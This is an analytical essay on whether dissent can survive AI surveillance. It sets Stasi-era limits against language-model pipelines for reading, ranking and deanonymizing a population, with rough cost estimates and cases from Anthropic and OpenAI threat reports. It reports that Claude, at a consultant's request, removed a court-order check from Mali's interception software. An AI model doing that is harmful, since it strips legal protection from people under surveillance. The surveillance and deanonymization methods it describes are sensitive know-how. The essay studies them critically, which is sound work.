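# Whether dissent can survive near-total AI surveillance and automated enforcement

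## What dissent has depended on until now

Political dissent is refusal or opposition directed at a government, from one person's unspoken contempt for the ruling party to a crowd large enough to bring that party down. Governments that punish dissent have first had to find it, and for most of history they relied on police who opened letters, informers who sat in bars and clerks who kept card indexes. More recently they have given part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), at first to systems that recognise faces and number plates and now also to language models, which can read, classify, translate, summarise and write text. Could people still oppose a government that used such systems to read everything they send, predict who will resist, and punish without human officers?

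Before AI, East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, took surveillance about as far as a state could with paper, tape recorders and people. Historians have since read its files, and *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015) collects short essays by several of them.

### Six levels of dissent

Acts of dissent differ in what the dissenter sacrifices and in how much the act threatens the government. "Survive" also means something different for each kind of act.

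1. Private disbelief. A person rejects the government and tells nobody. This survives as long as people can still form the opinion, which depends on schools and news at least as much as on police.
2. Quiet non-compliance. People avoid or delay what the state wants without announcing why. Some East German farmers and fishermen were still running half-private cooperatives in the 1980s, two decades after the state had officially completed collectivisation. Such conduct survives if it stays ambiguous, or if punishing it costs the state more than ignoring it.
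3. Talk among trusted people, including the many jokes about the Stasi. Here survival means that two people can speak and be fairly sure that no one else hears.
4. Public criticism, such as leaflets, petitions and slogans on walls. In 1988 somebody wrote "Liberate us again!" on a Soviet tank memorial in Schwerin. Criticism of this kind needs either a critic whom the police cannot name or one who will accept the penalty, and it has to reach some readers before officials remove it.
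5. Organised groups, like the peace, environmental and human rights circles that met under the roof of the Protestant church in the 1980s. A group survives if it can recruit and keep working for months or years, even with informers among its members.
6. Mass protest able to change a government. This has to succeed only once, so for it to survive is simply for it to remain possible.

In East Germany, many people dissented at the lower levels and very few at the upper ones. Christian Halbrock, one of the historians in Münkel, writes that a considerable part of the population rejected the system but only a vanishingly small minority protested openly; most people kept their distance from the protesters to avoid endangering themselves. A government could therefore leave most dissent untouched and be quite safe, provided that dissent never rose past the third level.

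Room for dissent came largely from three limits on the state. The state could collect more information than it could read, its rulers could not see what people privately thought, and the people it relied on to carry out repression might refuse.

### Collecting more than anyone could read

On 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, the Stasi employed about 91,000 people full time. Jens Gieseke, also in Münkel, gives the ratio as one employee for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one for almost 600 at the Soviet KGB, and judges that the Stasi was probably the largest secret security apparatus in the world relative to population. The BStU, the federal agency that kept the Stasi's files after 1990, counts 189,000 informers in addition to the staff. DW's news report *Citizen Spies* (2008) cites an earlier estimate of 174,000 and gives the country's population as 16 million.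 On the higher figure, staff and informers together made up roughly one in 57 people.

The Stasi's daily work suggests something less than the "total surveillance" of East German society that, according to the BStU, these numbers made possible. In his chapter on informers in Münkel, Bernd Florath warns that the number of informers is a poor measure of how deeply the Stasi reached into society. Some informers only lent out a flat for secret meetings, while others reported on every neighbour without restraint, and just under 4,000 worked inside circles that the Stasi regarded as hostile. From the 1960s on, only a fairly small part of the full-time staff dealt with opponents. The rest ran the growing bureaucracy of mass surveillance, which included passport control and even the shop in the Politburo's housing estate.

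The gap between collecting and reading was clearest in the post. The postal service had to pass all mail to the Stasi, according to the Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's diagram *Schaubild Postkontrolle*. Stasi staff, working in rooms that ordinary postal workers could not enter, then picked out the letters of people under watch. Reading the letters was harder. An internal Stasi thesis put one evaluator's output at about 800 items a day, but Arno Polzin, in Münkel, doubts that evaluators could sustain this rate, given the different handwriting, the varying length and the growing list of things to look for. By the 1980s machines in the Leipzig district could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters in a shift, but the Stasi did not have the staff to evaluate letters at that pace across the country.

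Polzin estimates that in the late 1980s the Stasi could have tapped at most 4,000 domestic phone calls at once, and that it had far too few people to analyse what it recorded. Its taps always targeted a particular person or number, so someone whose name had not yet come up had a good chance of going unheard. Halbrock reports that the Stasi left many acts of resistance unsolved.

Hardly anyone knew at the time that the Stasi had too few people to read what it collected. It kept its failures secret because its power rested partly on the widespread belief that it knew everything. Students assumed that every seminar group contained at least two informers, conscripts assumed there was one in every barrack room, and people commonly believed that the Stasi listened to practically every call. People censored themselves for listeners who were often not there, so the shortage protected them less than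 it might have.

The constraint was a shortage of labour, and from 1983 the state's poor finances prevented much further hiring. AI affects this same constraint. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the development and use of six AI systems for surveillance, policing and targeting in countries from the United States to China, and describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance at scale.

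### What rulers could not see

Even if the East German leadership had read every letter, it would not have known what its people thought, because they wrote with the censor in mind. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly supporting what one privately rejects. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) applies the idea to citizens who feign loyalty under surveillance while their grievances build up, so measures of compliance mislead the ruler about how discontented they are.

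Dictators have an information problem because fear makes citizens and officials hide the truth from them. Florath writes that when a state punishes contradiction as hostility, citizens speak with great caution and conceal their convictions, and the state loses any reliable source of information. For example, the Stasi gave East Germany's party leadership no warning of the uprising of June 1953. Building workers in East Berlin struck against a ten per cent rise in their work quotas, and within days there were protests in more than 700 places.

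The leadership responded by demanding regular reports and recruiting informers, whose numbers grew into the 1980s. But the people most willing to inform were poorly placed to hear anything. More than 33,000 citizens who worked secretly for the Stasi were publicly known to be loyal to the state, so their neighbours and colleagues did not confide in them. The Stasi wanted recruits who seemed less close to the ruling party, the SED, yet about half of its informers were party members, compared with 18.5 per cent of adults.

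Officials falsify information too. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that in China today, local authorities have reason to suppress alerts when the central government wants stability and to inflate threats when it wants vigilance, and that the firms selling surveillance software have reason to overstate its reliability. Information can also reach a ruler who does not want it, as happened in East Germany. Münkel's chapter describes how Walter Ulbricht, the party leader, was furious in 1957 over the Stasi's reports on the public mood. He called them damaging to the party and said they spread the enemy's agitation by legal means. The regular bulletin ended that year. In November 1989 Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, told parliament that his ministry had reported all the country's difficulties and that the leadership had not always taken notice. He had good reason to shift the blame,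 but the events of 1957 make his complaint easier to believe.

The ruler's ignorance protected individual disbelievers from the police, but disbelievers couldn't identify each other either, which holds back the kind of protest that people join only once enough others have. Not knowing who disbelieved also frightened the rulers. Florath traces the growth of the informer network to the shock of 1953 and the wish never to be surprised again.

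Whether AI changes any of this is disputed. Anastasopoulos and Lian hold that it only masks the problem, since the systems learn from signals that a fearful population has already censored, and since any cut-off for "suspicious" will either flag innocent people or miss real opponents. Their argument is most convincing for systems that learn from public behaviour. A government that could also read private messages could compare what people post with what they tell their friends, so preference falsification would conceal much less. But even software that could detect what frightened citizens think might not help a ruler who, like Ulbricht, objects to what it finds.

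### People who might refuse

Somebody has to carry out each arrest and interrogation and fire each shot. In the autumn of 1989 the Stasi was, in Gieseke's words, armed to the teeth, but its staff did not resist the opening of the Wall, the citizens who occupied their offices, or the dissolution of their ministry. Gieseke traces this to a slow inner decay in the 1980s. The leadership feared for its image abroad and no longer let the Stasi strike as hard, West Germany often bought the freedom of political prisoners, and the reforms of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev undermined the staff's picture of the enemy. Gieseke describes helplessness more than defection, meaning refusal by soldiers, police or officials to carry out repression, but the effect for the crowds outside was much the same.

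The state had long worried about its own enforcers. An employee who managed to leave the Stasi faced surveillance for life, and in 1981 the state executed a Stasi employee for attempted espionage. Informers could leave more easily. Once they had told a friend or a pastor what they were doing, they were useless as agents, so the Stasi broke off contact and closed the file, though it persecuted some of them afterwards. Florath writes that many informers left this way in the 1980s.

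Rulers' dependence on people to carry out repression did not always protect protesters. Soviet tanks ended the 1953 uprising in East Germany, and the authorities then arrested about 15,000 people and convicted 2,500. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's government survived the country's largest protests since 1979 by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than thirty thousand people may have died. Both governments relied partly on foreign forces, who presumably had fewer ties to the crowd. A ruler who doubts his own soldiers has an incentive to find other people, or machines, that will not hesitate.

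Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, thinks this incentive drives much of autocrats' demand for AI. Until the late 1980s, he told J.J. Gould in an interview, autocrats most often lost power to coups by rivals inside the regime, but since then the threat has shifted towards mass revolt and electoral defeat. AI tools are expensive to develop, but in his view they are cheaper and less politically risky than relying wholly on security forces. Even so, in his own example of China's Xinjiang region, he says tens of thousands of officers carry out the policing that the software directs, so much of the old dependence on people remains.

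### Near-total surveillance and automated enforcement

Near-total surveillance means that a state can collect and analyse most communications, movements and payments of most people. Automated enforcement means that software or machines impose penalties or use force without an official deciding or acting in each case. No state has fully achieved either.

Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Chinese citizens still respond to monitoring by using coded language and moving from public posts to private chats. They argue that present systems are good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but much worse at picking unknown opponents out of millions. They also call a perfect police state mathematically impossible. That may be right, but a state does not need perfection to crush organised groups. A state that missed a fifth of its opponents could still make it nearly impossible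 for the rest to meet.

The closest large-scale case to automated enforcement may be the health code that China used during the Covid pandemic, a coloured status on a person's phone that could decide whether they might travel, enter public places or leave home. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Software imposed the penalty, but officials had chosen the targets. Elsewhere, people may have less of a role than the rules suggest, for example when an officer who could refuse approves whatever the screen shows. Sania and colleagues identify weak compliance by the people who use the systems as one of the features that enable authoritarian practices, because it nullifies the human oversight that exists on paper.

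End-to-end encryption and metadata both affect how far state surveillance can reach. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and receiver's devices can read it. Metadata is data about a message (who, when, where, how long) rather than its content.

The Stasi had too few people to read everything it collected, could not see what people privately believed, and in the end could not rely on its own staff. Which of these three limits does AI remove, and does anything replace them?

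## How language models read a whole population's messages

Language models most directly ease the shortage of people to read messages. A state that collects messages in bulk can use the models to read them in a series of computing jobs, and a few officials can then decide what to do about the results.

### From a phone call to a file

The work has six steps: collection, transcription and translation, sorting by topic and political leaning, extraction of names and places, linking, and ranking. For example, a teacher might phone a colleague over a bad line and say, "The others are coming to Awa's on Friday." She means a meeting about unpaid wages.

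The state collects traffic from phone networks, social media and whatever else it can reach, and stores the audio and text with their metadata. For the teacher's call, it stores a recording, the two phone numbers, the time and the phone masts nearest to each caller. End-to-end encrypted messages leave only metadata, unless the state gets into a device or places someone inside the group. Errors start at this stage. For example, the teacher may be using a SIM card that her brother registered. Bulk records also contain a lot of junk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, noted that the call records the National Security Agency received between 2016 and 2018 included duplicates and numbers that businesses used for marketing.

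Transcription turns the recording into text, and translation puts that text into a language the officials read. Speech software tends to do worst with noisy lines, dialects, callers who mix languages, and names. Here it might transcribe "coming to a war on Friday", and every later step works from that text. Translation once required staff who knew the language. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, described an operator in China who spied on Uyghurs in Syria without knowing Arabic. The operator used Claude to turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into structured records in Chinese.

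To sort messages, a language model takes the text and a description of the categories that interest the state, and returns labels. Censors long did this with word lists. In its monthly digital rights report, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) mentions a leaked 2020 list of 5,241 sensitive words and phrases that ByteDance used to censor its Chinese apps. People can get around a word list with a new nickname or a pun, but a language model processes the whole sentence and may still identify its subject.

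Language models also spare the state the work of labeling thousands of samples by hand, which earlier text classifiers usually required. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) cites research which found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could produce classifiers accurate enough for many operational tasks from only a few examples. It also cites a warning by other researchers that such classifiers could identify political dissent at scale.

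Anthropic saw one commercial version of this step in June 2026. An account it ties to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts from users in Iran and the Gulf. For each batch, Claude returned the posters' location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding. The ratings are the model's own estimates, and Anthropic describes no check of them against the posters' actual beliefs. Jokes, sarcasm, quotations of an opponent and preference falsification can all mislead a classifier.

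Extraction pulls out the names, places, dates and numbers in each message and stores them in searchable database fields. From the teacher's call it might produce a person (Awa), a place (Awa's house), a day (Friday) and an event (a gathering). The software may choose the wrong Awa out of several thousand, and it can't identify "the others" unless they were named in an earlier call.

Linking combines these fields with everything else the state holds into one file per person. Two Iranian units in Anthropic's report entered their findings in a shared system, "Arman", where a person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action". Much of the material can come from sources other than messages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted a proposal for a system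 to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs travelled. In September 2026 Hong Kong's chief executive announced an "AI City Brain" to integrate data from government departments in real time. A senior official said it was not meant for surveillance of individuals, but HRIC is still worried because the plan includes a police-led incident platform and sets no clear limits on access or retention.

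Linking a message to the wrong person is hard to undo, because it puts one person's words into another person's file. If the state wrongly believes that a SIM card belongs to a teacher's brother, it will record him as the one going to a war on Friday.

Ranking covers every file and gives officials a short list. States ranked people before language models existed. According to Hussain, an NSA programme called SKYNET scored the communication metadata of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. Language models let a state rank people by what they wrote as well as by whom they called. The short list still has the cut-off problem that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe.

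Errors accumulate along the chain. If each of the five steps after collection were correct 95 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, about 77 per cent of messages would be processed without an error. A state looking for people who repeatedly appear in conversations about strikes can tolerate this error rate, because one garbled call matters little among a thousand that the software read correctly, but it matters a great deal to a person whose file rests on that call alone.

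### What the reading costs

A country of 50 million people who each send 100 messages a day would produce 5 billion messages daily. Language models process text in tokens, chunks averaging about three-quarters of an English word. A short message comes to perhaps 40 tokens, which would make the daily total 200 billion. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read every message once for $20,000 a day, or about $7.3 million a year. This is about 15 cents per inhabitant per year.

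Ten cents per million tokens is an assumed cost of running a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, beyond its maker's control. The total is proportional to this price, so the year's reading would cost $730,000 at one cent per million tokens and $73 million at a dollar.

At 800 items a day, the rate in that optimistic internal Stasi thesis, the same job would take 6.25 million evaluators, or one inhabitant in eight. Text messages are much shorter than letters, but even if each evaluator worked ten times as fast, the state would still need 625,000 people.

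The simple sum leaves out some costs. A model needs instructions with every batch of messages, and writing labels usually costs more per token than reading. Suppose the state sends 25 messages at a time with 500 tokens of instructions, and the model writes 20 tokens about each message at four times the reading price. A larger, more capable model might cost $3 per million tokens. Phone calls need transcription first. If everyone spends ten minutes a day on the phone, with two people on each call, the country produces 250 million minutes of audio a day, which software might transcribe for a tenth of a cent a minute. All these prices are assumptions too.

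| What the state does | Assumed price | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model reads every message once | $0.10 per million tokens | $20,000 | $7.3 million |
| The same, with instructions and written labels | $0.10 to read, $0.40 to write | $70,000 | $26 million |
| Larger model reads every message once | $3 per million tokens | $600,000 | $219 million |
| Small model reads everything, larger model rereads 1 per cent | $0.10 and $3 | $26,000 | $9.5 million |
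| Software transcribes every phone call | $0.001 per minute | $250,000 | $91 million |

Under these assumptions, voice costs far more than text, almost entirely because of transcription. Once transcribed, the calls amount to only about 50 billion tokens a day, which the small model could read for $5,000. Languages other than English often need more tokens for the same sentence, so the text rows could be several times too low for some countries. Even so, the most expensive row comes to less than $5 per inhabitant per year. The cheapest sensible arrangement is to have a small model read everything and pass on one message in a hundred, which repeats the ranking step with software as the first reader.

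People still have to review the messages the software flags. If it flags one in 10,000, officials receive 500,000 a day and need about 625 evaluators, assuming each reviews 800 a day as the Stasi's did. If it flags one in 1,000, they need 6,250. The number of evaluators now depends mostly on how many alerts officials are willing to receive.

### What the NSA could not do with its data

An obvious objection is that a rich and technically skilled state has already tried collecting everything, with poor results. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large set of documents about the agency's mass collection of communications. James Ball, who worked on the story for the *Guardian*, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA struggled to justify the programme to Congress. After spending billions of dollars, it could show only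 that the system had helped to catch a single donation of $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014), a divided oversight board recommended in January 2014 that the programme storing nearly every American phone record be closed. The board could not find one threat to the United States where the records had made "a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation.

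Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which also achieved little. The NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program*, reports that 15 intelligence reports cited these records and that the FBI learned something new from two of them. In one of those cases, the FBI vetted the person and took no further action. Between 2015 and 2019, the new programme led to one significant investigation.

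The NSA program also cost more than $100 million over three years, according to PCLOB, or roughly nine cents per record, and errors in its data kept recurring after the agency tried to fix them. The small model in the example above would read a message for 0.0004 cents, less than a twenty-thousandth of that cost per record. Tokens would therefore be a minor item in a real surveillance budget compared with the equipment at the phone companies, the engineers and the cleaning of bad data. The $7.3 million in the table covers only the reading and is a poor guide to the cost of the whole system.

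Ball attributes the NSA's failure to collecting more data than it could analyse in real time. He argues that AI has closed this gap, so that pervasive surveillance is now a matter of "policy and budget priorities alone". The cost calculations support him on the budget. But the call records that disappointed the oversight board showed which number called which, and when, not what was said. A language model would not have helped much with those, and reading more messages would uncover few terrorist plots in a country where hardly anyone is plotting.

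Dissent is a much easier target than terrorism. Where disbelief is as common as it was in East Germany, a government that looks for disbelievers will find millions. It can also act on weaker evidence, because a political police force may be content to visit a few thousand critics and let the rest hear about it, whereas a counterterrorism agency has to show that it stopped something. The NSA's record is good evidence that bulk collection does little against rare crimes, but much weaker evidence that it would fail against ordinary critics.

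By writing "alone," Ball also leaves out the first step, which is collecting the messages. A state can cheaply read only what it can obtain in readable form, and much private conversation is now end-to-end encrypted.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

No one has yet documented a state that uses language models to read all its people's private messages. The nearest case is Mali, where Anthropic found that one Claude subscriber had built an interception platform called Lakana 360. The subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service. The platform covers the country's three mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards.

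The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It recognises a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flags people who use encryption or a virtual private network (VPN), infers secret meetings and matches people against the national biometric register. When an official enters a phone number, a language model writes an intelligence dossier on the person who uses it. Malian law requires a court order before the state can obtain some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude left this check out of the code for the dossier component. The control is now off by default there, and the data are kept indefinitely.

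Claude wrote the software, but a different model, running on the service's own machines, reads the intercepts, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account did not affect the platform. In Mali, AI replaced both the engineers who would have built such a system and the analysts who would have written the dossiers.

Lakana 360 also differs from the system in the cost example because its model writes a dossier only when an official asks for one, although the platform collects from everyone. At ten cents per million tokens, a model could read everything a person texted in a year for about 15 cents, so a state need not decide in advance whom to read. The Stasi could tap only people it already knew about, whereas Lakana 360 may already hold last year's calls by a Malian whose name first comes up this year. Anthropic does not say how many dossiers the platform has produced or link any arrest to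 it, but notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil-society members.

The Iranian operators worked on public posts. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it links, with high confidence, to two units serving Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit analyzed who interacted with whom in 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor, about one for every 4,000 tweets. Anthropic's summary refers to hundreds of thousands of posts. At 40 tokens a tweet, reading all 155,216 tweets with the small model in the example above would cost 62 cents.

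The same unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Iran has about 90 million people, so if the claim is true, the unit was still choosing its targets, and it chose them from people who had spoken in public. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write tools, much as the Malian consultant did. One was a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested users' identities from social networks.

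The Chinese religious-affairs case is the clearest example of AI replacing human readers. Anthropic says that an intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts has shrunk to a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. It describes one operator running four streams of work at once. The operator entered material in several languages and received Chinese-language dossiers that followed internal templates, with sections on each person's China-related activities, scandals and points of leverage. The targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong practitioners, and some were private citizens. Anthropic could see the operator's sessions but not the office's past staffing records, so its claim about the former teams presumably rests on what the operator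 wrote.

Other Chinese accounts in the report did similar office work. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government database and produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A police academy student obtained a document that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring, a coercive summons or interception on the way to file a petition. A local state security bureau wrote up its daily routine as a manual on using AI. A contractor's pipeline scored 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity, which a couple of clerks could have done.

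OpenAI's disclosures are similar, although its users mostly wanted help with planning. In 2025 it banned someone who was drafting project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The user did not use OpenAI's models for the monitoring, and OpenAI could not tell whether the tool ever ran. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would scrape posts by "key persons", download their videos, analyse everything in bulk and send out risk alerts. It gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it.

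OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most informative of these cases, in which a person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on operations against critics at home and abroad. The reports described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with open-weight models on local machines, which OpenAI does not control. According to the reports, teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and the operation had 300 human operators there. OpenAI could not confirm the claims about the models. If the staffing figure is right, the operation still employed many people despite using AI, although they were posting and harassing as well as reading.

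Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. His company's cases fit this, since the people on the lists are exiles, clergy, petitioners and ethnic minorities, whom these governments were already watching. But the cases would look the same even if some governments had gone much further, because the people who get caught using a foreign chatbot are mostly officials and contractors speeding up jobs they already had.

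### What one company can see

A company can report only on its own users. OpenAI calls its 2025 findings a "limited snapshot" and says they seem to show individuals using ChatGPT rather than agencies adopting it. Neither company offers its models in China, so the Chinese operators were getting around a block as well as breaking the usage rules. A well-funded agency has little reason to do that, because it can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no outside company logs its use. The disclosures therefore probably undercount this kind of surveillance, especially by the most capable states.

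The Anthropic and OpenAI reports also contain little evidence of results. The companies can see what a user asked for and what the model wrote, but usually not whether an official read it, whether it was accurate, or what happened to the person it named. OpenAI also uses these findings to argue for "democratic AI" over the Chinese version, which does not make the cases untrue but may influence which ones it publishes. Both companies look for users who break their rules, so a government that bought the same services under contract and stayed within the terms would not appear in the reports.

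A lack of more powerful models is unlikely to stop a government that wants to read its whole population's messages. Axios notes that every surveillance case in Anthropic's report involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos class. Klein told Axios that some operators switched to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards and bans made Claude too much trouble to use. Anthropic can't see what they do after they switch.

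## How anonymous critics are identified

A government that reads every message still has to work out who wrote the unsigned ones. A critic who posts under a made-up name, or writes on a wall at night, is safe only while nobody can identify them. Police can identify the critic from the text itself, from camera footage, or from commercial records that link an account to a customer.

### Matching the words

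Even before language models, an investigator could identify a pseudonymous user by noting the personal details in their posts and checking them against likely people. This took hours per account, so most users were safe because they were not worth that much time. Language models first automated the collection of details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a 2025 system in which four cooperating models extracted personal details from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. Its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to find the person.

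Lermen and colleagues automated the search as well. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised each user's posts, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They gave each summary to a language model that could search the web. The model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

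In this test, the software correctly named 67 per cent of the people who could be found (its recall), and 90 per cent of its guesses were right (its precision). Police who want fewer mistakes can ignore the guesses the software rates as doubtful, which raises precision but lowers recall.

Web searches are too slow and costly for very large numbers of people, so the researchers also built a cheaper method. A model summarizes each account's posts in a profile of jobs, places and interests. Software converts each profile into a list of numbers, with similar profiles getting similar numbers, and shortlists the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to those of the person sought. Stronger models then read the shortlist, choose the best candidate or none, and give a confidence score.

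The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99 per cent precision, the method found 45 per cent of them, or roughly 445 correct matches with four or five wrong ones. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent. The share the newer method found fell slowly as the pool grew. At 90 per cent precision, it was 68 per cent among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers give a rough estimate of 45 per cent among a million.

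Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their own LinkedIn address are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. They also tried their web-searching model on 33 scientists in a set of interviews that Anthropic had released without names. The model identified nine, apparently correctly, and misidentified two.

A more serious doubt is whether the method works when the police hold no writing by most critics to match. If only one critic in 10,000 had identifiable writing in the files, the researchers estimate that a simpler version of their method would still find about 9 per cent of those critics, and that 90 per cent of the names it gave would be correct. But they tested only 5,000 people who had no match, and the estimate holds only if the software wrongly named none of them. If it wrongly named one in 5,000, then 10,000 searches would produce on average two false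 names and 0.09 true ones, or more than 20 people wrongly named for every critic correctly identified.

Identifying an anonymous critic by writing style depends heavily on what the state already has on file. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked a model to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author 1.2 per cent of the time when the model used web search and its own knowledge, and 78.1 per cent of the time when it had a database of journalists' earlier articles. A state that stores most people's messages under their names, as Mali's interception platform can for the country's phone users, has a similar database for most of its population.

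Such a state would not need a foreign company's model either. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and asked models to name the person behind each one. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases, and two of them used open-weight models. Even without web access, three open-weight models named 15 to 28 per cent from what they had learned in training. People who introduce themselves on Reddit have more information about themselves online than most, so these rates would be lower for an ordinary citizen.

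### Faces and footage in Russia

Facial recognition uses similar matching. Software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among photographs the state already holds, such as passport pictures. Investigators can also follow a person from camera to camera, backwards or forwards in time, until the person enters a building or pays for something.

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone in the Moscow metro, and according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the metro's surveillance system identified him. A lone protester can avoid informers by telling no one his plans, but cameras can still recognise his face. Glukhin took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court in September 2022, but the court could still rule because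 Glukhin had complained before then. The judgment is a precedent for the states that remain members.

Russian police continued to use cameras against people for minor acts of protest. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* describes Sonya, a 15-year-old from the Stavropol region who wrote the surname of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop in February 2026. Anti-extremism police were monitoring the district, and in June a court sentenced her to 70 hours of compulsory labour. Yuri, a pensioner in Astrakhan, wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom.

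Global Voices does not report that facial recognition identified either of them, and an officer who knew the neighbourhood might have recognised them from the footage alone. It does report that the authorities used facial recognition to arrest activists after the 2021 protests. Police came for Yevgeny Yesenov the day after a rally, and a court sentenced him to four years in a penal colony. He served a year and a half. Global Voices calls the 2021 arrests the first in Russia to result from analysing surveillance video, although the metro system had picked out Glukhin two years earlier.

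By 2023, Moscow had connected more than 220,000 video devices to one storage and processing centre, according to a book by the journalist Andrei Zakharov that Global Voices cites. In a city of about 13 million, that is one device for every 60 people, close to the ratio of Stasi staff and informers to East Germans.

Someone like Sonya gets little protection even if such systems confirm known suspects far better than they find unknown ones, as Anastasopoulos and Lian think. The police may start without a suspect, but they know from the slogan where to look and roughly which hours of footage to watch. They then have to name one person on a recording, which is much easier than judging the loyalty of millions. The Russian cases don't show how often this works, because they are all successes and nobody outside the police knows how many slogan cases remain unsolved.

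### Buying the connection

Sometimes a company has already recorded who is behind an account. Suppose a woman criticises the government on X under a pseudonym and once uses that account to log in to a food delivery service. The delivery company's records now link the account to her name and address. Anyone who buys those records can identify her by looking up the account, without a language model and with little risk of naming the wrong person.

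Ball describes this method in the United States, where he says federal agencies can legally buy bulk datasets. Linking a TikTok account to a shop for a discount would be enough to expose the account's owner. He presents the method's use against protesters as a near-future scenario and does not document a case.

Sellers often remove names from phone location data, but this protects people less than it appears to. Lermen and colleagues cite research by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and others, who found that four times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. A buyer who knows where a critic was on four occasions, perhaps from the critic's own photographs, can usually pick out the right phone and then see where it is at night.

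Governments with fewer legal limits on collecting personal data have less need to buy it. Zakharov writes that Moscow's authorities have collected comprehensive data on residents since as early as 2014 and use AI to combine different agencies' records in a single database.

### Does rewriting help?

One defence against text matching is to have a model on one's own computer rewrite everything before posting it. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight model small enough for an ordinary laptop. The model read five samples of a person's writing, described the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, and then rewrote new texts to hide those habits. An attribution program's score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 66 to 26 for ten bloggers and from 77 to 21 for nine reviewers. When the attacker retrained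 the program on rewritten reviews, its score on reviews rose to 35.

The rewriting cut the program's score by more than half even then, but it mainly removes habits of style. Lermen and colleagues' software relies mostly on what people say. If a critic mentions her hospital, her twins and her move from the north, those details will remain after a model changes her punctuation.

Wen and Li tested defences against models that use such facts. They took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee, altered them in several ways, and ran 12 set-ups on the altered versions. The table gives the average share of people identified and the share for Kimi K3, an open-weight model and one of the strongest.

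| Change to the interview | Average of 12 set-ups | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
| Names masked | 62% | 85% |
| Names masked, then text paraphrased | 46% | 65% |
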